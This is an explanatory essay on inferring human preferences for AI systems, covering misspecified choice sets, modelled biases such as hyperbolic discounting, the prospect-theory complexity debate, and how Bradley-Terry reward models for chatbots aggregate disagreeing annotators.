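Adding the missing option doesn't tell a programmer what to build, either. If a car must hit either a woman or a man, treating them equally still leaves one of them dead. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics don't influence the decision. Impartiality rules out some reasons for choosing a victim, but the car still needs a rule for choosing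 one. It could pick at random, alternate, or stay on course and hit whoever is in front of it. Participants in their study found staying on course the most attractive, although earlier papers had usually assumed a random choice.

### Options that people never considered

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that people had options they never considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper, fuller packet is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

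If a person chooses something outside the robot's list of options, the robot can detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on safe behavior. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied cases in which the choice is on the list. They sorted these cases by whether the person had considered the best available option and by how the robot's list overlapped with the person's actual one.

They tested each kind of error on four grids of 400 squares, some containing lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best path on their own list. The robot then inferred how the person felt about lava and about taking longer, and planned its own path. The table gives the average regret over 24 runs. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real list.

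| Did the person consider the best option? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's options, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's options, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's options, plus others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's options, plus others | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 for every kind of error, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few runs with very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

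The first two rows are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a person would choose the same path from list X as from list Y. If the person's real list is X and the robot assumes Y, the robot may do worse than it would have done with the right list, say by 3. If the real list is Y and the robot assumes X, it does better by 3, because the right and wrong lists now lead to each other's conclusions. When both situations are equally likely, the average regret is 0. In practice they probably aren't, since it seems easier for a researcher to include options the person overlooked than to leave out options the person had.

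The last row is so much worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a walker who dislikes mud knows of only two paths, with five and six muddy stretches, and takes the one with five, although dry and nearly dry paths also exist. Each muddy stretch is worth −1 to someone who dislikes mud, 0 to someone who is indifferent and 1 to someone who likes it. With β = 1, the chance of taking the path with five stretches is as follows.

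| Muddy stretches on the assumed paths | Dislikes mud | Indifferent | Likes mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 (the real list) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 0, 2, 5, 6 | 0.6% | 25% | 26% |
| 0, 2, 5 | 0.6% | 33% | 95% |

With the real list of paths, the robot correctly leans toward thinking the walker dislikes mud. When the list also contains the better paths, the robot rules out dislike but can't tell whether the walker is indifferent to mud or likes it. When the list leaves out the path with six stretches, the walker seems to have chosen the muddiest path available, and the robot concludes that they like mud.

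Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options, which makes it less likely that something worse than the person's choice is missing. The evidence that long lists help is weak, because the average of −0.04 comes from runs that varied by about 0.5. This advice also wouldn't have helped with the peanuts. The shopper noticed only one packet, which was already on the robot's list, so nothing on the list had to be worse than what they bought. A longer list can also contain near-duplicates, which mislead a Boltzmann model as the hiker's two routes on the left did.

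The lists in these runs were random, so the averages don't show how much damage real oversights do. In one further run, Freedman and colleagues gave the simulated person a more realistic blind spot: the person considered only paths that ended at a square called the goal, because "goal" sounds like the place to finish. The robot treated that square as one source of reward among others. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person missed it and showed the robot a long path through some lava instead. The robot learned badly from this, with a regret of 0.67.

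### Noticing that something is missing

A robot can detect a choice that its model rules out more easily than a missing feature, because a Boltzmann model assigns some probability to almost any behavior. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because a robot that is unsure which reward function is right still assumes that one of its candidates is. They propose that the robot also estimate how well any of its candidates explains the person's behavior, and learn less from the person when none explains it well.

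One way to do this is to estimate β instead of fixing it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug, and the only feature in its model is distance from a laptop. A person who wants the mug to stay low over the table pushes the arm down four times. Three pushes happen to move it away from the laptop, and one moves it closer. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that distance is worth 1 to the person or −1. If β is fixed at 5, the odds that the person wants more distance are e^(5 × 2), or about 22,000 to 1. If the robot estimates β from the pushes, it gets about 1.1, because three out of four is a weak pattern, and the odds are only 9 to 1. With two pushes each way, the estimate of β would be 0, and the robot would correctly learn nothing about the laptop.

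The robot can't tell from a low β what is missing, or whether anything is, because the person may just be clumsy. The method also works poorly when a known feature closely tracks the missing one. In the transplant example, age explains the choices about as well as it would if the person had a real but noisy preference for younger patients, so a system would have little evidence that a feature is missing.

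More recent work deals with a related problem, in which the robot knows about a feature but the person's demonstrations don't show how much it matters. Someone who is concentrating on keeping a mug upright may pass a laptop at all sorts of distances. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

P(path) is proportional to exp( Σ βᵢ·θᵢ·φᵢ(path) ), summing over features i,

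where φᵢ is the amount of feature i along the path and θᵢ is its weight in the reward. If βᵢ is 0, the person wasn't attending to the feature, and their paths are equally likely whatever θᵢ is. The data look the same if θᵢ is 0 because they don't care.

Merker and colleagues look for features that vary widely between demonstrations. If five paths all pass the laptop at about 30 centimeters, the person was probably controlling the distance. If the distances range from 10 to 60 centimeters, the person either didn't care about distance or didn't manage to show it. What counts as a wide spread depends on the task, so the researchers compare the spread with that of simulated paths from robots that did or didn't take the feature into account. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. In simulations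 and in a study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests produced more accurate rewards than random requests did.

Asking for another demonstration means more work for someone who has already struggled with the task. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers have the robot show two paths and ask which is better. Before asking, the robot discards what it had inferred about the poorly demonstrated features, so that its questions focus on them, and keeps what it learned about the rest. In simulations, after five questions, the paths that the learned weights ranked highest had 13% higher reward than with a standard method for choosing questions.

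They also tested the method on 12 people. Concentrating the questions and telling people which feature to focus on each made the rewards more accurate, and doing both worked better still. This guidance made the questions easier to answer, but people didn't significantly prefer having it, and one liked balancing the features without it. The researchers told participants what to value and told the robot which feature was poorly demonstrated, so the test shows only that good questions help once the robot has identified such a feature.

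Directing people's attention also has a drawback. In simulations with one poorly demonstrated feature, the robot that explained its questions improved at first and then got worse. It kept learning that people wanted more distance from the laptop, but it learned nothing about how to weigh that distance against keeping the mug upright. Merker and colleagues suggest directing people's attention more broadly again as the robot learns about the poorly demonstrated feature.

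Both methods start from a list of candidate features and use a language model to judge which are relevant to the task. The robot will rarely ask about a feature that the language model judges irrelevant, and it can't ask about one that nobody listed. In the kidney interviews, none of the six features gave the ages of a patient's children. Keswani and colleagues asked people for their reasons and found that some cared about the children's ages.

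## Who decides which behavior counts as a mistake to be corrected?

A model can include every feature and option that matters to a person and still leave open which of their choices are mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that could help anyone quit. Bob may value smoking, or he may not value it but have a powerful addiction and either deny the health risks or think he would start again whatever he did. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behavior across a wide range of situations, so researchers have little reason to reject it based on its predictions.

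Steinhardt and Evans would expect an AI assistant to avoid encouraging Bob's smoking, for example by not offering him cigarettes at random moments. They say this wouldn't impose anyone else's values on him, because his continued smoking doesn't show that he values it. People use what they know about addiction to judge whether Bob smokes because he values it or because he is addicted, and that knowledge is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

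### Five now or eight tomorrow

Researchers often describe lapses of self-control with *hyperbolic discounting*. In a simple version, a reward of size A that arrives after D days has a present value of

A / (1 + D).

Suppose a cigarette is worth 5 to Bob, and skipping it is worth 8, which he receives a day later as better health.

| When Bob chooses | Value of the cigarette | Value of skipping it |
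|---|---|---|
| With the cigarette in front of him | 5/1 = 5 | 8/2 = 4 |
| Ten days ahead | 5/11 = 0.45 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

Bob smokes today and sincerely plans to skip the cigarette ten days from now. When that day comes, he smokes again.

Bob prefers a reward of 5 now to 8 tomorrow, but he also prefers 8 in eleven days to 5 in ten. Ordinary discounting, which multiplies a reward's value by a constant factor γ for each day of delay, can't explain both choices. The first choice requires γ to be below 5/8. The ten extra days in the second choice reduce both values by the same proportion, so that choice requires γ to be above 5/8. An algorithm that assumes ordinary discounting has to treat one of the choices as noise.

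The hyperbolic formula fits both choices, but it doesn't determine which ranking is Bob's own. One researcher may treat 5 and 8 as his values and the discounting as a bias, and conclude that he wants to skip the cigarette. Another may treat his impatience as part of what he wants, and conclude that he wants to smoke today. Both use the same formula and numbers, so they predict the same behavior.

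Leaving the bias out of the model can also distort the values inferred from behavior. Steinhardt and Evans simulated someone who has nine days to write a paper and finishes it on the last possible day. They set the penalty for doing the tedious work at 1 and used two models to infer the value of finishing. After six days of delay, a model that allowed only for random errors assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less than 1. When the person finally did the work, the model attributed their choices mostly to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly its original level. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

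### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, designed an algorithm that infers people's preferences, beliefs and biases together. It uses Bayesian inference to compare possible explanations of a person's choices. Each explanation specifies how much the person values each option, what they believe about the world, how steeply they discount the future, how noisy their choices are, and whether they foresee their own lapses. A *naive* person expects to stick to their current plan, while a *sophisticated* person knows when they won't.

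In the test cases, someone is walking to lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut store. Suppose the donut is worth 5 and the café 8, and the café is one step beyond the store. The numbers are then the same as Bob's, with steps in place of days. A naive person ten steps away sets out for the café but stops for a donut. A sophisticated person takes a longer route that avoids the store.

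If someone heads for the café and ends up with a donut, the algorithm infers that either their choices are very noisy or they are naive. If they are naive, the algorithm can learn a good deal about what they value from the lapse. The café must be worth more than about 5.5 to them, or they wouldn't have set out for it, and less than 10, or they would have walked past the store.

In a harder case, someone has a donut on two days and takes the long way round to the café on a third. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that they prefer donuts. Evans and colleagues' algorithm gave a 59% probability that they prefer the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three lunches, 54% said the person preferred the café.

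That comparison is weak evidence, since 54% of 50 people is close to an even split. Another experiment is more convincing. The researchers showed 120 people two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations for a new walk. They rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Without those earlier trips, people who wrote their own explanations more often mentioned simple preferences or false beliefs, such as the walker not knowing about a closer donut store.

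Agreement with human judges shows that the algorithm is built on the same assumptions about temptation that the judges hold, and those assumptions may be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard for evaluating the algorithm as a priority for future work. They also designed it to output the undiscounted values as the person's preferences, so they had already decided that the discounting was a bias.

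### When a bias makes behavior more informative

Researchers can't check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan therefore simulated people whose rewards and biases they had chosen. They took the standard calculation of an optimal policy and changed one part at a time to produce eight kinds of departure from optimal behavior, including random errors, optimism, an illusion of control and several forms of short-sightedness.

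In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, an algorithm that knew the person's bias could often infer the reward better from biased behavior than from optimal behavior. This was true at some strength for seven of the eight biases, all except a distorted response to gains and losses.

In one driving simulation, a driver wants to move into a lane with two slower cars. The driver has one of four possible reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the cars under all four, so the merge reveals almost nothing about which one applies. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but goes off the road to overtake if it matters enough, so this driver's behavior reveals more.

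Chan and colleagues measured accuracy by *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the algorithm gives to the true reward function. The last column converts the average loss back into a probability.

| Steps planned ahead | Average log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

When learning from the most far-sighted driver, the algorithm did no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four reward functions. The differences were smaller when the researchers inferred rewards with a second method and had a car follow them. On a scale where driving straight ahead scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 100, the car scored 94, 98 and 86 after learning from drivers who planned three, five and seven steps ahead.

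These gains depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, the inferred rewards could be worse than if the algorithm had ignored the person's behavior. For example, suppose a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward of 1 because they can't see a more distant one, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. An algorithm that accounts for the short-sightedness learns nothing from the choice, so it leaves the probability of each value at 50%, for a log loss of 0.69. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, the value in Chan and colleagues' comparison, assigns a probability of almost 1 to the distant reward being worth 0. If the reward is worth 2, the algorithm has given that value a probability of about 1 in 22,000, for a log loss of 10. Averaged over the two cases, its loss is about 5.

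A roughly correct model of the bias often helped. Algorithms that assumed the right bias at the wrong strength, or the wrong form of short-sightedness, often did better than those that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task.

To correct for people's biases, researchers need to know which biases people have. In a simulation, the programmer decides what the simulated person wants, and therefore which behavior counts as a bias. Researchers studying real people disagree about which behaviors are biases, even for some of the best-known patterns in psychology.

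### Lotteries without risk

*Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risks. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, but people tend to pay more than that for it. They tend to pay less than $22.50 for a 90% chance of $25. The pattern reverses for losses, which people also tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains (loss aversion). Many economists have interpreted these patterns as preferences about risk.

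In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) looked for the same patterns in choices without any risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery, the participant receives the contents of one box picked at random. In what Oprea calls the lottery's *mirror*, the participant receives the average of all 100 boxes, which here is $22.50 for certain. The mirror is about as hard to work out as the lottery, but anyone who values it above or below $22.50 has made a mistake that can only lose them money.

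Participants valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors by choosing between each one and a rising series of fixed payments. Two of the 12 lotteries mixed gains with losses to measure loss aversion. For example, if half of a lottery's boxes contain −$10 and half contain $12, its mirror pays $1 for certain, so someone who prefers $0 to the mirror gives up a dollar.

The main experiment had 184 of the study's 673 participants. The pattern of over- and undervaluing was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in one kind of task also tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% of participants fitted the usual interpretation by showing the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, while 59% showed them at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries.

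Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes that people make when something is hard to value. He argues that they reveal little about tastes for risk, and that policymakers shouldn't accommodate them. His argument would also apply to a machine that invests someone's savings. If the person turns down a coin toss that wins $15 or loses $10, the machine has to decide whether they care more about losses than gains or just misjudged what the toss is worth.

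### Were the participants confused?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025). They found that 75% of participants got at least one of the questions testing whether they understood the instructions wrong. The other 25% mostly valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts and valued mirrors at the amount the mirrors paid out.

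Simonsohn reported on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of the participants, compared with about 3% in earlier studies, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. Some participants probably thought the mirrors were lotteries. Careless answers can also produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a random price between $0 and $25 will name $12.50 on average, which is too high for a mirror worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50.

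In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answered that the questions were meant to train people and that their errors fell sharply as they received feedback. He also showed that the result depended on using medians. In every task, the *mean* value that people who had made no errors gave the mirrors still departed from the correct one in the direction prospect theory predicts. The link between a person's errors in mirrors and in lotteries remained about as strong, and he considers this link the main evidence that lotteries are hard to value.

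Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the median as closer to what most people did. The median and the mean can both be accurate. If 80 people value a mirror at its true $2.50 and 20 careless people average $12.50, the median is $2.50 and the mean is $4.50. Oprea's case would then depend on the 20 careless people. Oprea points out that about three quarters of the errors among the people who understood best went in the direction prospect theory predicts. But someone picking prices at random would also err mostly in that direction, because the correct answers lie near the ends of the scale.

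New experiments have also produced conflicting results. Ferdinand Vieider found that people made nearly identical choices between pairs of options whether or not risk was involved, while Wu found large differences.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the patterns can appear without risk but sees Oprea's findings as support for prospect theory. This is because Kahneman and Tversky had written in 1979 that departures of this kind lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences" and had traced them to general principles of perception. Part of the disagreement is about the word "preference", which economists commonly use for whatever people choose, whereas Oprea reserves it for a ranking that matters to the person's welfare. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says it is "not quite right" that his paper rejects prospect theory,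 which has always been a description of behavior.

Oprea and Wakker agree on the point that matters most for value learning, which is that the patterns are errors that shouldn't guide decisions made on someone's behalf. Wakker was one of the economists who proposed resetting a patient's loss aversion before choosing a treatment. The main challenge to this view comes from a larger set of experiments.

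### Three tests that disagree

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to detect mistakes, using more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In a typical task, people chose between a sure payment and a chance of winning $30. The sure payment was $1 above the lottery's average value in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take the sure payment half the time. People took it about three quarters of the time, and the researchers asked whether this caution was a mistake.

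| Sign of a mistake | How often people took the sure payment | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|
| The person misstates the odds or payments | 75% when they stated them correctly, 67% when they didn't | Caution isn't due to misunderstanding |
| The person has little confidence in the choice | 78% when more confident, 43% when less confident | Failing to be cautious is the mistake |
| The same pattern appears where it clearly loses money | 76% with risk, 64% in similar tasks without risk | Caution is a mistake |

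The last test is Oprea's method, which relies on a pattern that turned out to be fragile. Bernheim and colleagues used the same visual format for tasks with and without risk, as Oprea had done. In the tasks without risk, people took the simple payment 60% of the time, and this fell to 53% when they were reminded that the task involved no risk. In the tasks with risk, the figures were 78% and 76%. In the main experiment, people who had described a riskless task as risky took the simple payment 71% of the time, compared with 53% for everyone else. Most of the pattern in riskless tasks therefore seems to come from people who think they face a risk. This weakens the argument that caution is a mistake, though it doesn't prove that caution is a preference.

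The confidence test has a different problem, which is that people often doubt their choices for reasons that don't suggest a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people why they had doubted some of their choices. For the risky choices, the reason they rated most important suggested a possible mistake only 22% of the time. Half the time, it was worry that the option they had picked might turn out badly, which can happen after a good decision.

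Testing for misunderstanding is more reliable but misses many mistakes. In the riskless tasks, which always had a right answer, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had just described the payments correctly. Bernheim and colleagues consider such misses less serious than false alarms. A second test may catch a mistake that the first one missed, but a false alarm throws away good evidence of what someone wants.

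### Who should have the last word?

Steinhardt and Evans mention a common proposal to rely on what people choose after reflection. Their premise is that people's decisions tend to be closer to their true values when they take more time, consult experts or try out the options. Bob might read about the health risks and go a month without cigarettes before deciding. This leaves the decision with Bob and, unlike the economists' purified preferences, doesn't require a perfectly rational agent inside him.

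But Bob, like Joe with his cake, may answer differently at different times. More thought may not change what he wants ten days ahead or what he wants with the cigarette in front of him, so someone has to decide that the view from ten days ahead counts for more. That is often reasonable, because Bob may plan more calmly when he isn't craving a cigarette. But people can also undervalue a pleasure because it is far away, and then the earlier view would be the mistaken one.

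Researchers can instead apply a theory of rationality, as Oprea and Wakker do. Chatbot developers do the same when they correct a reward model for raters' preference for long answers. A machine can calculate the correction even when it can't ask the person. This works well if no one disputes the standard. For example, almost anyone would agree that someone who takes $20 instead of a certain $22.50 has made a mistake.

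Bernheim and colleagues raise the best objection. Evidence can show that a person misunderstood the options or overlooked a consequence, but they doubt it could ever show that someone who understood everything was pursuing the wrong goal. Economists may say that people give their health too little weight when they buy sugary drinks. But if a buyer knows all the risks and still thinks the drink is worth it, no fact will prove them wrong. The same goes for Bob if he isn't in denial. Correcting him anyway would replace his goals with the researcher's.

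A system could also correct nothing and treat whatever people do as what they want. It would then never discard a real preference as a bias, which is a considerable advantage when the tests for bias disagree. But an assistant that learned from Bob this way would conclude that he wants cigarettes and might start offering them.

Leaving behavior uncorrected isn't neutral either. Bob chooses nicotine patches when he orders from a pharmacy ten days ahead but cigarettes when he is at a kiosk, so whoever decides when to ask him also decides the answer. Researchers must also decide what counts as a choice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If a system labels the blow as an action, it treats the reflex as evidence of the pilot's values.

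None of these standards works for every case, but a machine may not need to settle the question completely. Bernheim and colleagues note that overruling people's free choices requires a high standard of proof. Some doubt that Bob values smoking is enough reason for an assistant never to suggest cigarettes, while still buying them when he asks. Before refusing to buy them, it would need to be nearly certain that he doesn't value smoking.

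## Do the reward models used to train chatbots carry the same assumptions?

Most of them do. A chatbot's reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, adjusting it to minimize the average of

−log σ( r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer) ),

which is how one fits a Bradley-Terry model to data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes this as the common way to train models that output a score. The main alternative is a generative reward model, which writes a critique before giving its verdict. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that it relies on the same formula.

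The reward model doesn't take the annotator's identity as an input. If 60% of annotators choose answer A and 40% choose B, the best fit is r(A) − r(B) = ln(60/40), or about 0.41. As with the 73% preference in the first section, the fit is the same whether the annotators disagree with one another or are each unsure, and the model treats the 40% as noise.

### When the majority cares less

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Poorer students may need that information to see how they could afford college.

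Suppose 60% of the customers prefer an answer that leaves out the grant (A) by 1 unit, and 40% prefer an answer that includes it (B) by 5 units. If everyone always picks their favorite, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. But the average advantage of A is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4,

so B is better by 1.4 on average.

Random errors can help here. If every customer follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, those who mildly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost always choose B. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks B higher. If β is above about 1.6, people make too few errors for this to work, and the reward model ranks A higher again.

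The average isn't the only reasonable standard. It assumes that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the company in their example never weighed these considerations before choosing a standard training method that favored the majority.

### A voting rule nobody chose

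With more than two answers, the result can also differ from what the majority wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair is equally likely to be compared, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This rule produced the ranking in Xing's example, where the best answer came second because raters struggled to follow it.

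Suppose the company adds answer C, a slightly worse version of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A gets 120 wins (60 against each rival) and B gets 140 (40 against A and 100 against C). C gets 40. B now has the highest score, although 60% still prefer A to B. If the company had added a worse version of A instead, A would still have the highest score.

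Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B would drop to 80 wins and A would come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) uses the term "ballot design" for decisions about which answers to show annotators, how to pair them and what instructions to give.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people always pick their favorite, no method can reliably rank answers by average value from pairwise comparisons alone. They also show that the standard method gets the order right if hidden context shifts the value of each answer randomly and independently, with the same distribution for every answer. A passing mood might roughly meet this condition, but family income doesn't, because it changes the value of one particular answer.

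To see what pooling does to a real reward model, the researchers used a public dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A model trained on both halves receives no information about which standard applied to which pair. The researchers tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

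| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, ranked normally | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, ranked by the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the proposed remedy, a model that gives each answer a distribution of possible scores. The distributions were wider for the combined data, so they did reflect the missing information, but this alone didn't make the model safer. The improvement came from ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions, which penalizes an answer that does well by one standard and terribly by the other.

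That is a sensible rule for harmful answers. It would be harder to defend for the Pell Grant, where it could favor whichever answer provokes the mildest dislike. The distribution shows that people disagree, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. The ratings model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also outputs a distribution, which can have two peaks when annotators split into two groups.

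### How much can the average user lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons describes a "mythical user". They calculate how badly a chatbot trained to please this user could serve real users. They assume each real user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

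Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5, and 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Against any other answer, A wins

0.2 × σ(5) + 0.8 × σ(−0.5) = 0.50

of the time. The other answers also split their comparisons evenly with one another, so the results contain nothing that singles out A. Yet its average value is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the rest. If each user provides only one comparison and there are many answers, any method will probably miss A and lose a factor of 2.5.

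In general, no method that gets one comparison per user can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. If training simply picks the answer with the highest score, the distortion of a standard reward model is at most the square of this number. For β = 1 that is 1.17, so the average user gets at least 85% of the best achievable value. The guarantee is so good because, at that β, even people's strongest preferences are noisy enough to show how strong they are.

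Developers rarely let training go that far. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot's behavior, measured by KL divergence, and this can make the distortion much worse. Suppose β = 10 and nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. Because of the few users who prefer B, it beats C about 2.5 times in 10,000, while A beats C about 2.2 times, so B gets a higher score than A. If the original chatbot almost never produces C, the penalty keeps C rare, and training mainly shifts the chatbot from A to B, even though B's average value to users is 500 times lower than A's.

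This case is extreme because, with β = 10, someone choosing between answers worth 1 and 0 would pick the worse one only about once in 22,000 tries. But the cause is ordinary. The model fits the pairs that people compare often at the expense of those they compare rarely, and the chatbot may have to choose between the answers in a rarely compared pair.

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this by not using scores. It looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix the penalty allows. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method always meets the bound above, with or without a penalty. *The Sign Estimator* also proposes changing the standard method, because it finds that the method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

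The results also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes, so the top model may not be the most useful on average. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns Gölz and colleagues because the ranking can depend heavily on which pairs people see.

### What a split vote means

A developer who knew which groups the annotators fell into could train a model for each group. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that if each annotator makes only one comparison, the developer can't work out the groups from the data, however many annotators there are.

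The proof uses two groups of equal size with exactly opposite values. For example, half of the annotators might like long answers and the other half like short ones just as strongly. If the first group picks the longer answer with probability p, the second picks it with probability 1 − p, and together they pick it half the time. This is true of every pair of answers, so the votes look as they would if no one cared about length.

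Asking people to choose from three answers solves the problem. Suppose the first group values a long answer at 2, a medium one at 0 and a short one at −2, and the second group has the reverse values. With β = 1, the first group picks the long answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%. The two groups together pick long 44% of the time, medium 12% and short 44%. Annotators who didn't care about length would pick each answer a third of the time.

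Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 econometrics paper. It shows that one choice per person from three or more options is enough to identify the distribution of values if rewards are weighted sums of known features, the features vary enough, and the options people see don't depend on their type. Many varied comparisons from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of weights, so this approach is impractical for a large model.

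They tested this with simulated annotators of three types, two of them exact opposites. An algorithm that sorted annotators into types predicted the choices of the two opposite types with 58% accuracy after training on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after training on pairs. For the third type, training on three-way choices gave slightly lower accuracy than training on pairs (63% against 65%). Models given each annotator's true type reached 71% to 77%, so adding a third option to each choice recovered only a small part of the missing accuracy.

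Even someone who doesn't need to know the groups may want to know why a vote was split. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations in which A and B each get half the votes, and two ways to tell these situations apart that require few resources.

| Situation | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Annotators decline to choose, if allowed |
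|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference varies randomly | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No one has a preference and everyone guesses | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The right response depends on the cause of the disagreement. If it is noise, a developer can average it away. If it is a lasting split, the chatbot could adapt to each user. If people have no preference, the developer might ask a better question or leave the matter open. Saravanan and colleagues prove that these cases can't be distinguished using only votes from anonymous annotators who must pick A or B. They tested their methods only on simulated data. Real annotators may repeat an answer because they remember it, which would make noise look like a lasting split.

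Knowing everyone's type doesn't remove all the difficulties. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers a dataset in which members of every type label every pair. If there are more than three types, any DPO-style method that is guaranteed to find the best policy has to throw away the pairs on which the types disagree. A developer can keep those pairs by training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

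### When no set of scores fits

Suppose three annotators rank three answers as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, by two to one each time. To match these votes, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score A ln 2 above B, B ln 2 above C, and C ln 2 above A, which is impossible.

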